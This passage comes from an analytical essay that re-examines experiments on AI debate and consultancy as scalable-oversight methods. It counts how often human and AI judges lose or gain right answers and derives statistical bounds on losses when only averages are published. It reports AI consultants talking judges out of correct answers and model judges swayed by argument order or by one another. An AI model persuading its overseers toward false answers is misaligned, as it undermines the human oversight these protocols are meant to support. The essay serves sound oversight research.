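Carro and colleagues also report that debate helped erroneous judges more than grounded ones (24.4 points against 8.5 in the group of 92). But debate corrected the wrong answers of both at about the same rate, 13 of 36 for erroneous judges (36%) and 6 of 18 for grounded judges (33%). The erroneous judges had twice as many wrong answers to correct. If every judge in the group had the overall loss and gain rates, the expected improvements would be about 26 points for erroneous judges and 7 for grounded ones, close to the reported figures. Carro and colleagues mention that room for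 improvement may explain part of the asymmetry, but on these counts it could explain nearly all of it.

Another 89 judges read a debate on one subtopic and then answered a question about a different subtopic of the same technology. The paper lists "belief reversals" for them too, with 11 judges going from right to wrong and 18 from wrong to right. These reversals don't belong in a loss or gain rate, because a judge can be right about Frontier and wrong about another supercomputer without having changed their mind.

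### Guessing again or following the consultant

Whether a consultancy judge was right at the start tells us very little about whether they were right at the end. The judges got about half the questions right before the consultancy and about half after. If their final answers were unrelated to their first ones, the loss rate would equal the share of all judges who ended up wrong (51%), and the gain rate would equal the share who ended up right (49%). That would mean about 21 losses and 19 gains, compared with the 18 and 16 that occurred. A standard test of independence doesn't rule out that the first and final answers were unrelated (p is about 0.18).

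The debate judges, by contrast, changed only four of their 38 initially right answers to wrong ones. If their final answers had been unrelated to their first ones, about 16 would have turned wrong.

Two very different processes could produce the consultancy pattern. If judges ignore the consultant and 85% of them answer by coin toss the second time, the loss and gain rates will both be 42.5%, and the losses will be noise. Both rates will also be 42.5% if 85% of judges adopt whatever the consultant argues and the consultant argues for the wrong statement half the time. In that case the consultant has enormous influence, and every loss occurs because an AI system persuaded a judge to abandon a right answer.

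Sorting the 80 judgments by which side the consultant took would settle the matter, but the paper doesn't report that breakdown for human judges. The data are public, so someone could probably check.

Two findings make it more likely that the consultancy judges followed the consultant than that they guessed afresh. First, the debate judges came from the same website and started with about the same confidence (58 on average, against 57), yet they rarely abandoned a right answer. If people tended to guess afresh whenever they were asked these questions, the debate judges should have done so too. The comparison is rough, because Carro and colleagues ran the protocols as separate experiments at different rates of pay, and because hearing both sides may itself make people less likely to change their answers. Second, the consultancy judges' confidence rose more (from 57 to 73) than the debate judges'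 did (from 58 to 68), and people who are guessing don't usually become more confident.

### Harm to knowledge or to lucky guesses

Even if the consultant caused the losses, it may not have destroyed much knowledge, since many of the right answers were probably lucky guesses.

The judges most likely to have known the subject are the grounded ones who also picked the right specific statement, 29 in each protocol. Of these, 2 ended up wrong after debate (7%, interval 2% to 22%) and 11 after consultancy (38%, interval 23% to 56%). These losses may not show harm to people who knew the subject, because the label "grounded" rests on one choice between two statements, and about half of the participants got it right, as they would have by guessing. People's general and specific answers agreed about 67% of the time, which shows some consistency but not necessarily knowledge, since a person who guesses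 that exascale computers don't exist will also answer the specific question consistently.

So the experiment gives decent evidence that judges who start out right are more likely to stay right after a debate than after a consultancy, but hardly any evidence of how often either protocol talks judges out of answers they know. Suppose only 10 of the 38 debate judges who started out right knew the answer. The four who switched to the wrong answer could all be among those 10, or none of them could, so the loss rate for known answers could be anything from 0% to 40%. Measuring that rate requires judges whose initial accuracy is well above 50%, or a way to separate confident answers from guesses.

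### COVID-19 claims and judges with strong views

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States about COVID-19 and chose 68 as judges. Half had mainstream views, and half were skeptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks don't work. The judges decided whether claims were true or false, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks. The researchers picked 121 such claims from a dataset whose labels are based on scientific articles.

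GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played the debaters and the consultant. It could cite a prepared pool of sources that included misinformation, and the judges couldn't consult that pool. Judges could ask questions in both protocols. Each judge took part in several sessions, for a total of 448 sessions of debate and 448 of consultancy.

For mainstream judges, Rahman and colleagues report that 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions went from right to wrong. These are shares of all sessions. Dividing by the share that started right (64.2% and 63.4%) gives loss rates of about 13% and 36%. The remaining counts follow from the published accuracies and the share of answers that changed:

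| Judges | Protocol | Sessions | Right before | Lost | Gained | Loss rate | Gain rate | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 232 | 149 | 20 | 36 | 13.4% | 43.4% | +6.9 |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 227 | 144 | 52 | 35 | 36.1% | 42.2% | −7.5 |
| Skeptical | Debate | 216 | 134 | 23 | 38 | 17.2% | 46.3% | +6.9 |
| Skeptical | Consultancy | 221 | 131 | 33 | 44 | 25.2% | 48.9% | +5.0 |

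The abstract says that the improvement was largest for mainstream judges, at 15.2% against 4.7% for skeptical ones, but these figures are the gaps in final accuracy between debate and consultancy. Compared with their own first answers, both groups improved by 6.9 points after a debate. Consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy by 7.5 points and raised skeptical judges' accuracy by 5. That difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.13) when Rahman and colleagues modelled it with an allowance for repeated sessions by the same person.

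### What the consultant argued for

This experiment also has the breakdown that is missing for the human judges in the technology experiment. Rahman and colleagues sorted the consultancy sessions by whether the judge started out right and by which side the consultant took:

| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Sessions | Answers changed | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 135 | 14 | 10.4% |
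| Right | The wrong answer | 140 | 71 | 50.7% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 83 | 62 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 90 | 17 | 18.9% |

The consultant influenced judges, who changed their answer in 14% of sessions when it agreed with them and in 60% when it disagreed. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often triggered resistance, but judges who faced disagreement changed their answer more often than they kept it. They did resist wrong answers better than right ones. A consultant arguing for the right answer persuaded three quarters of the judges who disagreed with it, and one arguing for the wrong answer persuaded half.

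In the 223 sessions in which the consultant disagreed with the judge, accuracy fell only four points, from 62.8% to 58.7%, because 62 gains offset most of the 71 losses.

A consultant arguing for the wrong side talked mainstream judges out of a right answer in 46 of 76 sessions (61%), compared with 25 of 64 (39%) for skeptical judges. This difference accounts for most of the gap between the two groups' loss rates. People with skeptical views may be less easily persuaded because they distrust an AI system that cites sources. Skeptical judges also abandoned a wrong answer more often while the consultant was defending it, in 13 of 47 sessions (28%) compared with 4 of 43 (9%) for mainstream judges.

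The breakdown also helps explain the near-chance results of Carro and colleagues. Over all 448 consultancy sessions on COVID-19, the loss rate was 31% and the gain rate 46%. If judges with the same 61% starting accuracy either knew an answer or tossed a coin, asking them the same questions again without a consultant would produce a loss rate of 31% and a gain rate of 50%. The breakdown shows that the consultant had a large effect. The totals look like guessing because the experimenters made it argue for the wrong side about half the time.

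The same could easily be true of the technology questions. If the 80 judges there had reacted to their consultant as the COVID-19 judges did, and half had faced a consultant arguing for the wrong statement, we'd expect about 31 changed answers, including about 12 or 13 losses. The study observed 34 changed answers, including 18 losses. We therefore don't need to assume much random guessing to explain the result, and it is more likely that judges were following their consultant.

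### Confident judges

Rahman and colleagues also report what they call harmful and beneficial update rates, which are the loss rate and the gain rate under other names, according to how confident the judge was at the start:

| Confidence in first answer | Loss rate, debate | Loss rate, consultancy | Gain rate, debate | Gain rate, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 11.8% | 40.7% | 61.5% | 53.6% |
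| Moderate (40–70) | 20.2% | 35.6% | 50.0% | 46.5% |
| Strong (70–100) | 13.1% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 41.9% |

If all the losses came from lucky guesses, they should mostly disappear among confident judges. In consultancy, the share of right answers that turned wrong fell only from 41% to 27% when judges were strongly confident. This is the best evidence in either experiment that a single adviser can change a judge's mind about something the judge actually believed. It doesn't quite show that the judge knew the answer, because many confident judges were wrong. Both groups of judges were overconfident, most of all at the top of the scale.

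Debate's loss rate barely depends on the judge's confidence. For confident judges it is 13%, not far above the 10% loss rate when a consultant agreed with a judge who was right. Perhaps people in this experiment switched away from a right answer about 10% of the time for reasons of their own. If so, debate caused few of the losses that occurred under it.

### Fewer losses, no extra gains

The advantage of debate over consultancy splits into two parts, the right answers that debate spared and the extra wrong answers that it corrected. In points of all judgments, they are:

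| Judges | From fewer losses | From more gains | Total advantage in net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology questions | +18.2 | +0.7 | +18.8 |
| COVID-19 claims, mainstream | +14.3 | +0.1 | +14.4 |
| COVID-19 claims, skeptical | +4.3 | −2.3 | +2.0 |

In every row, debate's advantage comes from fewer losses. Gains contribute a little on the technology questions, but only because the debate judges had more wrong answers to correct. They corrected a smaller share of them than the consultancy judges did (35% against 41%). If both groups had started at 50% accuracy, debate's advantage would have been about 14 points instead of 19. The only sign of more gains under debate is among the COVID-19 judges with low or moderate confidence, and those differences are well within chance.

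This is surprising because debate is meant to help judges find answers they couldn't reach alone. The consultant was wrong half the time and still corrected as many mistakes as a debate in which one side always argued for the truth. A likely reason is that a consultant who happens to be right is very persuasive because no one argues against them. In a debate, the opponent makes the judge less likely to accept a bad argument, but also less likely to accept a good one.

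Judge selection and practice give serious reason to doubt the size of the advantage in the COVID-19 experiment. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Careful, practised judges may be harder to talk out of a right answer under any protocol, which would lower the loss rate in the debates. The sessions also came from a few dozen people who each judged several claims, so significance tests that treat every session as independent overstate the evidence. Carro and colleagues didn't select their debate judges this way, used each person once, and found the same pattern, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

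Judges in both experiments were right less than two thirds of the time on their own, which favors debate. The break-even share, the proportion of questions judges must get right alone for debate's gains and losses to cancel out, is about 77% for the 92 debate judges on technology and 75% for the debate sessions on COVID-19. At the same rates of gain and loss, judges who started at 85% would have lost about 4 points on the technology questions and 6 on the COVID-19 claims. Neither experiment included judges that accurate, so the results can't establish whether the same rates would hold for them.

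## AI judges that already answer most questions correctly

Carro and colleagues also gave their technology questions to AI judges, and most of the commercial models answered about 85% or more of them correctly unaided. The team chose judges that rank below the debater, Claude Opus 4.5, on general benchmarks. The judge they studied most closely was Claude Sonnet 4, an older and weaker model also from Anthropic.

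Claude Sonnet 4 answered before and after each protocol, as the human judges did. It saw each debate twice, with the arguments in opposite orders, and the consultant argued for each statement in separate runs. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Protocol | Answers | Right before | Lost | Gained | Right after | Loss rate | Gain rate | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
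| Debate | 190 | 162 | 17 | 5 | 150 | 10.5% | 17.9% | −6.3 |
| Consultancy | 192 | 162 | 22 | 7 | 147 | 13.6% | 23.3% | −7.8 |

### The same loss rate with opposite results

Claude lost 10.5% of its right answers after a debate, the same share as the 92 people who judged debates on these questions. Yet debate lowered Claude's accuracy by 6.3 points and raised theirs by 16.3. Claude started with 85% of its answers right, compared with 41% for the people, and it corrected a smaller share of its wrong answers (18% against 35%). Swapping one of these at a time shows how much each matters:

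| Starting accuracy | Gain and loss rates | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| People's (41.3%) | People's | +16.3 |
| Claude's (85.3%) | People's | −3.8 |
| People's (41.3%) | Claude's | +6.1 |
| Claude's (85.3%) | Claude's | −6.3 |

Starting accuracy accounts for more of the 22.6-point difference between the two results than Claude's lower gain rate does, but how much more depends on which is changed first. If starting accuracy is changed first, it accounts for 20 points and the gain rate for the other 2.5. If the rates are changed first, the split is more even, at about 12.5 points for starting accuracy and 10 for the gain rate, because a low gain rate makes a bigger difference when there are many wrong answers to correct.

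Claude's accuracy fell because it had 162 right answers to lose and only 28 wrong ones to correct. Carro and colleagues suggest that the AI judges started with such high accuracy that they had little room to improve. That explains why Claude gained little, but not why its accuracy fell.

### How far to trust the comparison

The exact match between the loss rates is partly luck. The human rate is based on 4 losses out of 38, and the larger pool of 324 people who read these debates had a loss rate of 16%. At that pool's rates, a judge who started at Claude's accuracy would have lost about 8.5 points, more than Claude did. So Claude doesn't seem to abandon right answers unusually often by human standards, though we can't conclude much more from these counts.

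The difference in gain rates is less certain. Claude corrected 5 of 28 wrong answers, which gives a 95% interval of 8% to 36%, and a simple test of the difference from the human rate gives p of about 0.1. That interval is probably too narrow, because Claude saw each debate in both argument orders, so its 28 wrong answers may come from only about 14 subtopics. The overall fall in accuracy is also borderline. McNemar's test gives p = 0.017 on these counts alone and 0.068 after Carro and colleagues' correction for multiple tests.

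Many of the people were also probably guessing, while Claude's 85% accuracy must mostly reflect what it learned in training. Guessing again produces as many false gains as false losses on average. Claude had only 5 gains in total, so guessing probably explains no more than about 5 of its 17 losses. The experimenters also ran the commercial models at their minimum randomness setting, which should make chance reversals even rarer.

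The wording of the prompt is a bigger worry. The published prompt for the final decision after a debate shows the judge its earlier answer and tells it to decide only from its previous belief and the debaters' arguments, without relying on general knowledge. Most of Claude's right answers came from general knowledge, so if these runs used that wording, some of the losses may be due to the instruction rather than the debaters' arguments.

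Debate did better than consultancy with human judges because they kept more of the answers they had gotten right alone. Under consultancy, they lost 44% of those answers. Claude lost only 13.6% under consultancy, which left debate little room to improve. The difference between its 22 losses under consultancy and 17 under debate could easily be chance. The published consultancy prompt also doesn't show the judge its earlier answer, and that alone might make the judge a little more likely to change it.

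### Accurate judges that improved

Four other commercial models judged the same debates. Their starting accuracy was close to Claude's or higher, but their results were quite different:

| Judge | Answers | Right before | Lost | Gained | Loss rate | Gain rate | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 198 | 168 (84.8%) | 2 | 13 | 1.2% | 43.3% | +5.6 |
| GPT-4o | 198 | 171 (86.4%) | 11 | 8 | 6.4% | 29.6% | −1.5 |
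| Gemini 3 Flash | 198 | 184 (92.9%) | 0 | 6 | 0% | 42.9% | +3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 196 | 180 (91.8%) | 11 | 10 | 6.1% | 62.5% | −0.5 |

GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, is the most useful comparison because its unaided accuracy was within half a point of Claude's. Debate improved its accuracy by 5.6 points (p = .044 after correction), a net change about 12 points better than Claude's. Roughly 8 of those 12 points came from losing fewer right answers and 4 from correcting more wrong ones. A judge with high unaided accuracy can therefore still improve with debate, but only if its loss rate is very low. At GPT-5.2's starting accuracy and gain rate, a loss rate above about 8% would have lowered its accuracy overall.

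Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected the largest share of its mistakes, 10 out of 16, but its overall accuracy still fell slightly. Gain rates based on so few wrong answers are rough estimates.

Gemini 3 Flash kept all 184 of its right answers. If it received the same instruction to set general knowledge aside, the instruction doesn't make every model lose right answers, though Claude may have taken it more literally. Carro and colleagues also suggest that Claude may be too close in ability to the debater to benefit. That can't be the whole explanation, because they describe the gap in ability as smallest for the commercial models as a group, which includes GPT-5.2.

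### Small models and the order of the arguments

Three small open models did worse. Google's Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B from 74.4% to 62.8%, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2% to 58.6%. The Llama and Qwen drops were not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues report only average accuracies for these models, not how many answers changed in each direction. Gemma must have lost at least a third of its right answers, but the share could be far higher if it also corrected some of its wrong ones.

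They do report accuracy by argument order, which explains much of the decline. After debate, Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the true statement's defender spoke first and 27.3% of the time when that debater spoke second. For Llama the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%, so debate helped Llama in the first order and badly hurt it in the second.

A judge that always sided with the first speaker would score 50% over the two orders, whatever it knew beforehand. Showing every debate in both orders stops this bias from favouring the truth or the falsehood on average, but the judge still loses right answers in one order and gains some in the other. Gemma's losses are thus better evidence of a preference for the first speaker than of persuasive false arguments. Claude showed no significant order effect in the runs where Carro and colleagues tested for one.

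### An earlier report of the same problem

Khan, Hughes and colleagues had run into this difficulty two years earlier. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), they gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't read. Without the text, the judge's accuracy started near chance, which left a lot of room for improvement. Before choosing this design, they had tried debates without hidden information, including some with GPT-4 as both debater and judge.

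Dan Valentine, a co-author, described those attempts in an online discussion in 2024. He thought the debate transcript added a lot of noise to the judge's decisions and mostly reduced accuracy where the judge already did very well alone. Where the judge did badly alone, he thought the debaters were too weak to argue well because they were the same model as the judge. He gave no counts of gains and losses and cautioned that the group had tried for only a few weeks.

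Valentine also named a test that would change his mind. He would count it against debate if debate didn't help a judge of GPT-4's level, with stronger debaters and no hidden text, on tasks where the stronger model alone does much better than the judge. The GPT-4o runs come close to this test, and debate did not help, since GPT-4o lost 11 right answers and gained 8. But Carro and colleagues don't report how accurately Claude Opus 4.5 answers these questions by itself, so we can't tell whether it beats GPT-4o by enough for the result to count.

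### Judges told what to believe

An AI judge that knows most of the answers leaves experimenters few wrong ones to study. Carro and colleagues therefore ran the models again with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the task, that assigned them a belief about the general topic. The belief was true in half the runs and false in the other half. With these instructions, Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy went from 52.3% to 50.8% after debate and from 51.5% to 48% after consultancy. Neither change was significant. Splitting the runs by assigned belief gives a very different picture:

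| Assigned belief | Protocol | Answers | Right before | Lost | Gained | Loss rate | Gain rate | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Debate | 198 | 181 | 8 | 12 | 4.4% | 70.6% | +2.0 |
| False | Debate | 198 | 26 | 23 | 13 | 88.5% | 7.6% | −5.1 |
| True | Consultancy | 200 | 184 | 41 | 7 | 22.3% | 43.8% | −17.0 |
| False | Consultancy | 200 | 22 | 16 | 36 | 72.7% | 20.2% | +10.0 |

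The two consultancy shifts are unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001 and p = .008), but they nearly cancel in the average. The debate shifts are smaller and could each be due to chance (p = .50 and p = .13).

The belief assigned to Claude does not reliably show whether it can answer a question correctly before a debate. A true belief about exascale computing in general, for example, does not guarantee that Claude picks the right statement about one supercomputer. Before the debates, Claude got 17 questions wrong despite a true belief and 26 right despite a false one. Across the true-belief and false-belief runs, Claude lost 31 of the 207 answers it had right before the debates (15%), and 23 of those losses were in false-belief runs. Treating only the true-belief runs as known items would miss those 23 losses and suggest that debate does no harm to known items, because accuracy in the true-belief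 runs rose by 2 points.

Those 23 losses are poor evidence that debate destroys knowledge, however. If the experimenters tell a model to believe that exascale computers don't exist and it still picks the true statement about one, it has slipped out of its assigned role. The debate gives it another chance to play the part. Sorting the answers by whether they matched the assigned belief makes this clearer:

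| Protocol | Matched the belief before | Then moved away from it | Contradicted the belief before | Then moved into line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 353 | 21 (6%) | 43 | 35 (81%) |
| Consultancy | 362 | 77 (21%) | 38 | 23 (61%) |

After a debate, Claude changed four fifths of the answers that had differed from its assigned belief to match that belief. Such a change counts as a gain if the belief was true and a loss if it was false, so the 71% gain rate and the 88% loss rate in the debate runs largely reflect the same behaviour. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts may have given judges conflicting instructions, by telling them to answer from the assigned perspective but also to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. Some of the changes may therefore reflect how models resolve such conflicts.

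GPT-5.2 behaved similarly. Without an assigned belief, it lost 2 of 168 right answers after debates. With a false belief it lost 28 of 33 right answers, and with a true one it corrected 26 of 27 wrong answers. Its overall accuracy rose by only one point. With a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost all 7 of its right answers, but its accuracy rose by almost 17 points because it corrected 40 of 191 wrong ones. Neither model's loss rate in these runs reliably predicts how often it would lose right answers it reaches without an assigned belief.

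### Judges who persuade one another

AI judges can also lose right answers by talking to other judges. Carro and colleagues had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate and try to reach a unanimous verdict. In 188 panels, two of the three judges had been assigned a true belief, and the majority was right in 174 of these before the discussion. After the discussion, the panels had lost 20 of those right verdicts and corrected none of the wrong ones. But the experimenters counted panels that failed to agree as wrong. About 16 of all 386 panels, including those with a false-belief majority, failed to agree, so many of the 20 losses may be panels that reached no verdict rather than a wrong one.

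*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) studied a similar discussion among small models acting as graders. Each judge received a question, the reference answer and a solution written by another model, and decided whether the solution was correct. Three judges gave separate verdicts, then criticised each other's reasoning for up to five rounds, stopping as soon as all three agreed. If they still disagreed after the last round, the majority verdict was used.

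Three copies of Qwen3-4B reached 87.04% accuracy this way, compared with 87.81% for one copy alone, a difference of about 500 verdicts out of 64,824. When all three copies started with the right verdict, they kept it. The harm came from cases where they disagreed at first. Laddha and colleagues found that in 35% to 40% of these cases, a copy with the right verdict gave it up after reading the others' mistaken arguments.

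When the judges' verdicts are unanimous, the discussion ends before anyone can challenge them. Unanimous wrong verdicts are therefore never corrected, and the survival of unanimous right verdicts doesn't show that the judges would resist a good argument for the wrong one. Laddha and colleagues don't report how often a mistaken judge switched to the right verdict, so their results don't give a loss rate or a gain rate. Persuasion may not explain all of the small drop, since two of the three copies ran with added randomness and may have started with worse verdicts than the single judge.

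In their other results, better judges didn't always lose more accuracy. Of the five models tested in groups of three copies, the weakest, Llama-3.2-1B, had the largest fall in accuracy, from 65.5% to 63.0%. If every model had the same loss and gain rates, it would have fared best. It must have lost a larger share of its right answers than the others, corrected a smaller share of its wrong ones, or both.

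Stopping when the judges agree is still an easy way to protect known items, and it could work for debates between AI systems too. An experimenter could ask the judge each question several times and hold a debate only if its answers differ. This would protect most of the questions the judge reliably gets right, but it would leave its consistent mistakes uncorrected. Claude Sonnet 4 might do better under this rule, but GPT-5.2 would probably do worse, because it lost only 2 right answers and corrected 13 wrong ones.

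## What can be inferred when an experiment reports only averages

Counting gains and losses requires two answers to each question from the same judge, one with the protocol and one without. Many oversight experiments don't publish these pairs. Some never collect them, because one group of judges answers unaided and a different group uses the protocol. Others collect them but report only the accuracy in each condition. Two averages can't show exactly how many right answers a judge lost, but they set a minimum and a maximum for that number, and sometimes these are close together.

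### The smallest and largest possible loss

Write *a* for unaided accuracy and *b* for accuracy with the protocol. The lost share is the share of all items that the judge gets right alone and wrong with the protocol. If accuracy fell, the lost share must be at least *a* − *b*, since gains can only have offset some of the losses. It can't be more than *a*, because a judge can't lose a right answer it never had. It also can't be more than 1 − *b*, because every lost answer is one of the wrong answers at the end. Together:

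max(0, *a* − *b*) ≤ lost share ≤ min(*a*, 1 − *b*)

Dividing these limits by *a* gives limits on the loss rate. The gained share always equals the lost share plus *b* − *a*, so each extra loss implies one extra gain.

In the 200-question example, accuracy rose from 80% to 82%. Based on those averages alone, the protocol could have lost from 0 to 36 questions (0% to 18% of the 200) and gained from 4 to 40. It actually lost 24 and gained 28.

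The limits are often very wide. Of the 92 people who judged debates about technology, 38 were right before the debate and 53 were right after it, so the averages are consistent with any number of losses from 0 to 38. The true number was 4. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 162 right answers to 150, which is consistent with 12 to 40 losses, and the true number was 17.

### Why a larger experiment doesn't help

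In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) derived the same limits for any treatment whose outcome is either good or bad. One example is a website test in which each version gets clicks from half the users who see it. The new version may have affected nobody, or it may have won over every user who would not have clicked and put off every user who would have. Each user sees only one version, so the data fit both possibilities equally well. Kallus calls the share of people made worse off the "fraction negatively affected", which for a judge is the lost share.

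Kallus proved that the limits are as tight as they can be without further information. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right alone and 82 right with the protocol. If the 82 include all of the original 80, the judge has lost nothing. If they include all 20 questions the judge got wrong alone, they include only 62 of the original 80, so the judge has lost 18. Every number of losses between 0 and 18 is also possible with the same two averages. More questions or more judges would make the averages more precise but wouldn't show which number is correct. If separate groups of judges work with and without the protocol, even these limits require the groups to be similar in ability, which random assignment provides on average.

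An assumption about how the judge's final answers relate to its unaided ones can narrow the range. If the two were unrelated, the loss rate would equal the final error rate, 1 − *b*. In practice, judges tend to answer easy questions correctly both times, which makes losses rarer. The loss rate was below the final error rate in every group of human and AI judges whose debate and consultancy counts appear in full in the two previous sections. So 1 − *b* is a reasonable rough ceiling when nothing better is available, though the loss rate could exceed it if a protocol mainly misled judges about things they knew.

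### Calculating within subgroups

Results broken down by task can show losses that the overall average hides. Suppose an experiment has two equally large groups of tasks. With the protocol, accuracy falls from 95% to 85% on one and rises from 50% to 70% on the other:

| | Unaided | With the protocol | Smallest lost share | Largest lost share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 95% | 85% | 10% | 15% |
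| Second group | 50% | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Both, calculated by group | 72.5% | 77.5% | 5% | 22.5% |
| Both, from the pooled averages | 72.5% | 77.5% | 0% | 22.5% |

The pooled averages show a five-point rise, which could happen without any losses. The breakdown by group proves that the judge lost at least 5% of all items, because it lost at least 10% of the first group and gains in the second group can't cancel those losses. Since accuracy still rose five points overall, the judge must also have gained at least 10% of all items.

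The maximum stayed at 22.5% because 1 − *b* is the smaller of the two caps in both groups. Breaking the results down by group lowers the maximum when the smaller cap is not the same one in every group. If the second group had gone from 20% to 40%, the maximum lost share would be 37.5% based on the pooled averages but 17.5% based on the breakdown.

Kallus gives the general rule: calculate both limits within each subgroup, then average each limit across subgroups, weighted by subgroup size. The two limits are equal only if, within every subgroup, the judge is always right or always wrong in at least one of the two conditions. A single question meets this requirement if the judge always gives the same unaided answer to it. Calculating the limits question by question then gives the exact two-by-two table, so paired answers are the finest possible breakdown into subgroups.

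When subgroups are small, chance can inflate the calculated minimum loss. Suppose a judge has an 80% chance of getting each of 200 questions right, with or without the protocol. If the questions are split into 20 groups of ten, accuracy will fall in many groups by luck, and the calculated minimum loss will average about 7% of all items, all of it noise. Kallus warns that errors in the subgroup accuracies carry directly into the simple calculation, and develops a more robust estimator. A reader working from a published table is safer with a few large groups, chosen without looking at where accuracy fell.

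### Stories that the judge can't read

The debates Khan and colleagues ran in 2024 are still a useful case because the published averages look so favourable, although the models are long out of date. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test based on science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens (roughly 5,000 words). Each question offered two answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. Only the debaters could read the story, and a tool marked whether each of their quotations matched it.

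Debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both AI and human judges, but the limits on their losses are very different:

| Judge | Protocol | Unaided | With the protocol | Largest loss rate | Smallest gain rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Debate | 48% | 76% | 50% | 54% |
| AI | Consultancy | 48% | 54% | 96% | 12% |
| Human | Debate | 60% | 88% | 20% | 70% |
| Human | Consultancy | 60% | 78% | 37% | 45% |

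After the debates, the AI judges were wrong on 24% of the questions. They could have gotten all of these right alone, in which case they lost half of the 48% they got right alone. The human judges were wrong on 12% after the debates, so they lost at most a fifth of the 60% they got right alone. The minimum loss is zero in every row.

Even at a loss rate of 50%, the AI judges would have lost little knowledge, because they had almost none to lose. Without the story, a judge has to choose between two plausible answers by their wording alone, and the AI judges' 48% accuracy is about what random guessing would produce, so nearly all of their "known items" were lucky guesses. If their answers after the debate were unrelated to those guesses, they would get about 24% of these items wrong.

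Human judges did somewhat better than chance. If we simply assume that they either knew an answer or tossed a coin, they knew about 20% of the answers. The 12% they got wrong after the debates could then include anywhere from none to 60% of the answers they had known. The cap of one fifth applies to all their right answers, including lucky guesses, so it is a poor measure of harm to knowledge. Hiding the text is a good way to test whether a judge can learn from a debate, but it leaves the judge with hardly any knowledge for the debate to damage.

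The averages also don't show why human judges did 10 points better with debate than with consultancy. Debate may have turned fewer right answers wrong, as it did in the two experiments that recorded answers before and after the protocol. But the same four accuracies would result if both protocols turned right answers wrong on 10% of all items, and debate corrected wrong answers on 38% of items while consultancy corrected them on 28%.

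### Nine tasks, with and without hidden text

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues took the same approach to a wider set of questions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They sampled 128 questions from each of nine tasks, with Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 as debater and four models as judges. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In five "closed" tasks, which included mathematics, logic and general knowledge, the debaters and the judge had the same information. The ninth task used images. For the baseline, the judge answered directly, without seeing the article in the tasks that had one.

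| Judge | Debate against direct answers, hidden article | Debate against direct answers, closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues present the accuracies in charts, but the direction of each change is enough to show whether the judge must have lost right answers. When Gemini Pro 1.5 judged debates about a hidden article, its accuracy rose, so the minimum loss is zero. On the closed tasks its accuracy fell, so it must have lost at least as many right answers as the net drop. An average over all the tasks could have hidden that. Kenton and colleagues put less weight on this judge because it was the same model as the debaters, which makes it a poor stand-in for a weak supervisor. For GPT-3.5, the minimum loss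 is zero on both kinds of task, though it could still have lost many right answers on the closed tasks while improving overall.

The team could have counted these gains and losses, because their significance tests compared protocols on the same questions, which requires each question's result in each condition. But they released only example transcripts with the paper, not the code or the full data, and said they might release the code later.

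### Recovering the split from a p-value

If a paper reports the number of questions, both accuracies and the p-value of a paired test, a reader can often work out how many answers changed. This is possible because, for a given net change, the result is less significant when more answers changed in both directions.

Claude Sonnet 4's debate results provide a check. Its number of right answers fell by 12, and the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.017. Having 16 losses and 4 gains would give p = 0.012, and 18 losses and 6 gains would give p = 0.023. Only 17 losses and 5 gains fit both the drop and the p-value, and those are the true counts.

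For larger experiments there is an approximate formula. Convert the p-value to the number of standard errors it represents, *z*, and express the net change as a number of questions:

number of changed answers ≈ (net change ÷ *z*)²

For GPT-3.5 on the 640 closed questions, p = 0.037 corresponds to a *z* of about 2.1. If debate had raised its accuracy by 2 points, or about 13 questions, roughly 38 answers would have changed, with about 25 gains and 13 losses. A rise of 4 points would imply about 151 changes, with 88 gains and 63 losses. These figures are only illustrative. The formula assumes that each question is either right or wrong, but Kenton and colleagues asked most questions twice with the answers in swapped order, so a question can be half right.

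Newer models have done better on tasks of this sort. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that debate improved on the baselines in both code and logic when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6, when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro, and when a smaller Qwen3.5 model judged a larger one. Two other pairings did not improve. The paper's explanation is that these judges either summarised the critic's reasoning without engaging with it or were already as good as the critic at telling right from wrong. Counts of gains and losses would help test the first explanation, since a judge that ignores the arguments should change its answers about as rarely as one that is asked again without them.

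### Separating correct work from incorrect work

When the judge's job is to accept or reject a piece of work, researchers often report the two kinds of error separately, which makes useful subgroups. *VeRA* (2026) compared a single GPT-5.2 judge with a debate system on 195 candidate answers to 58 problems. In the first of three runs, the single judge wrongly accepted 25 incorrect answers and wrongly rejected 28 correct ones. The debate system made 4 and 21 such errors. The limits follow from those four numbers and the totals:

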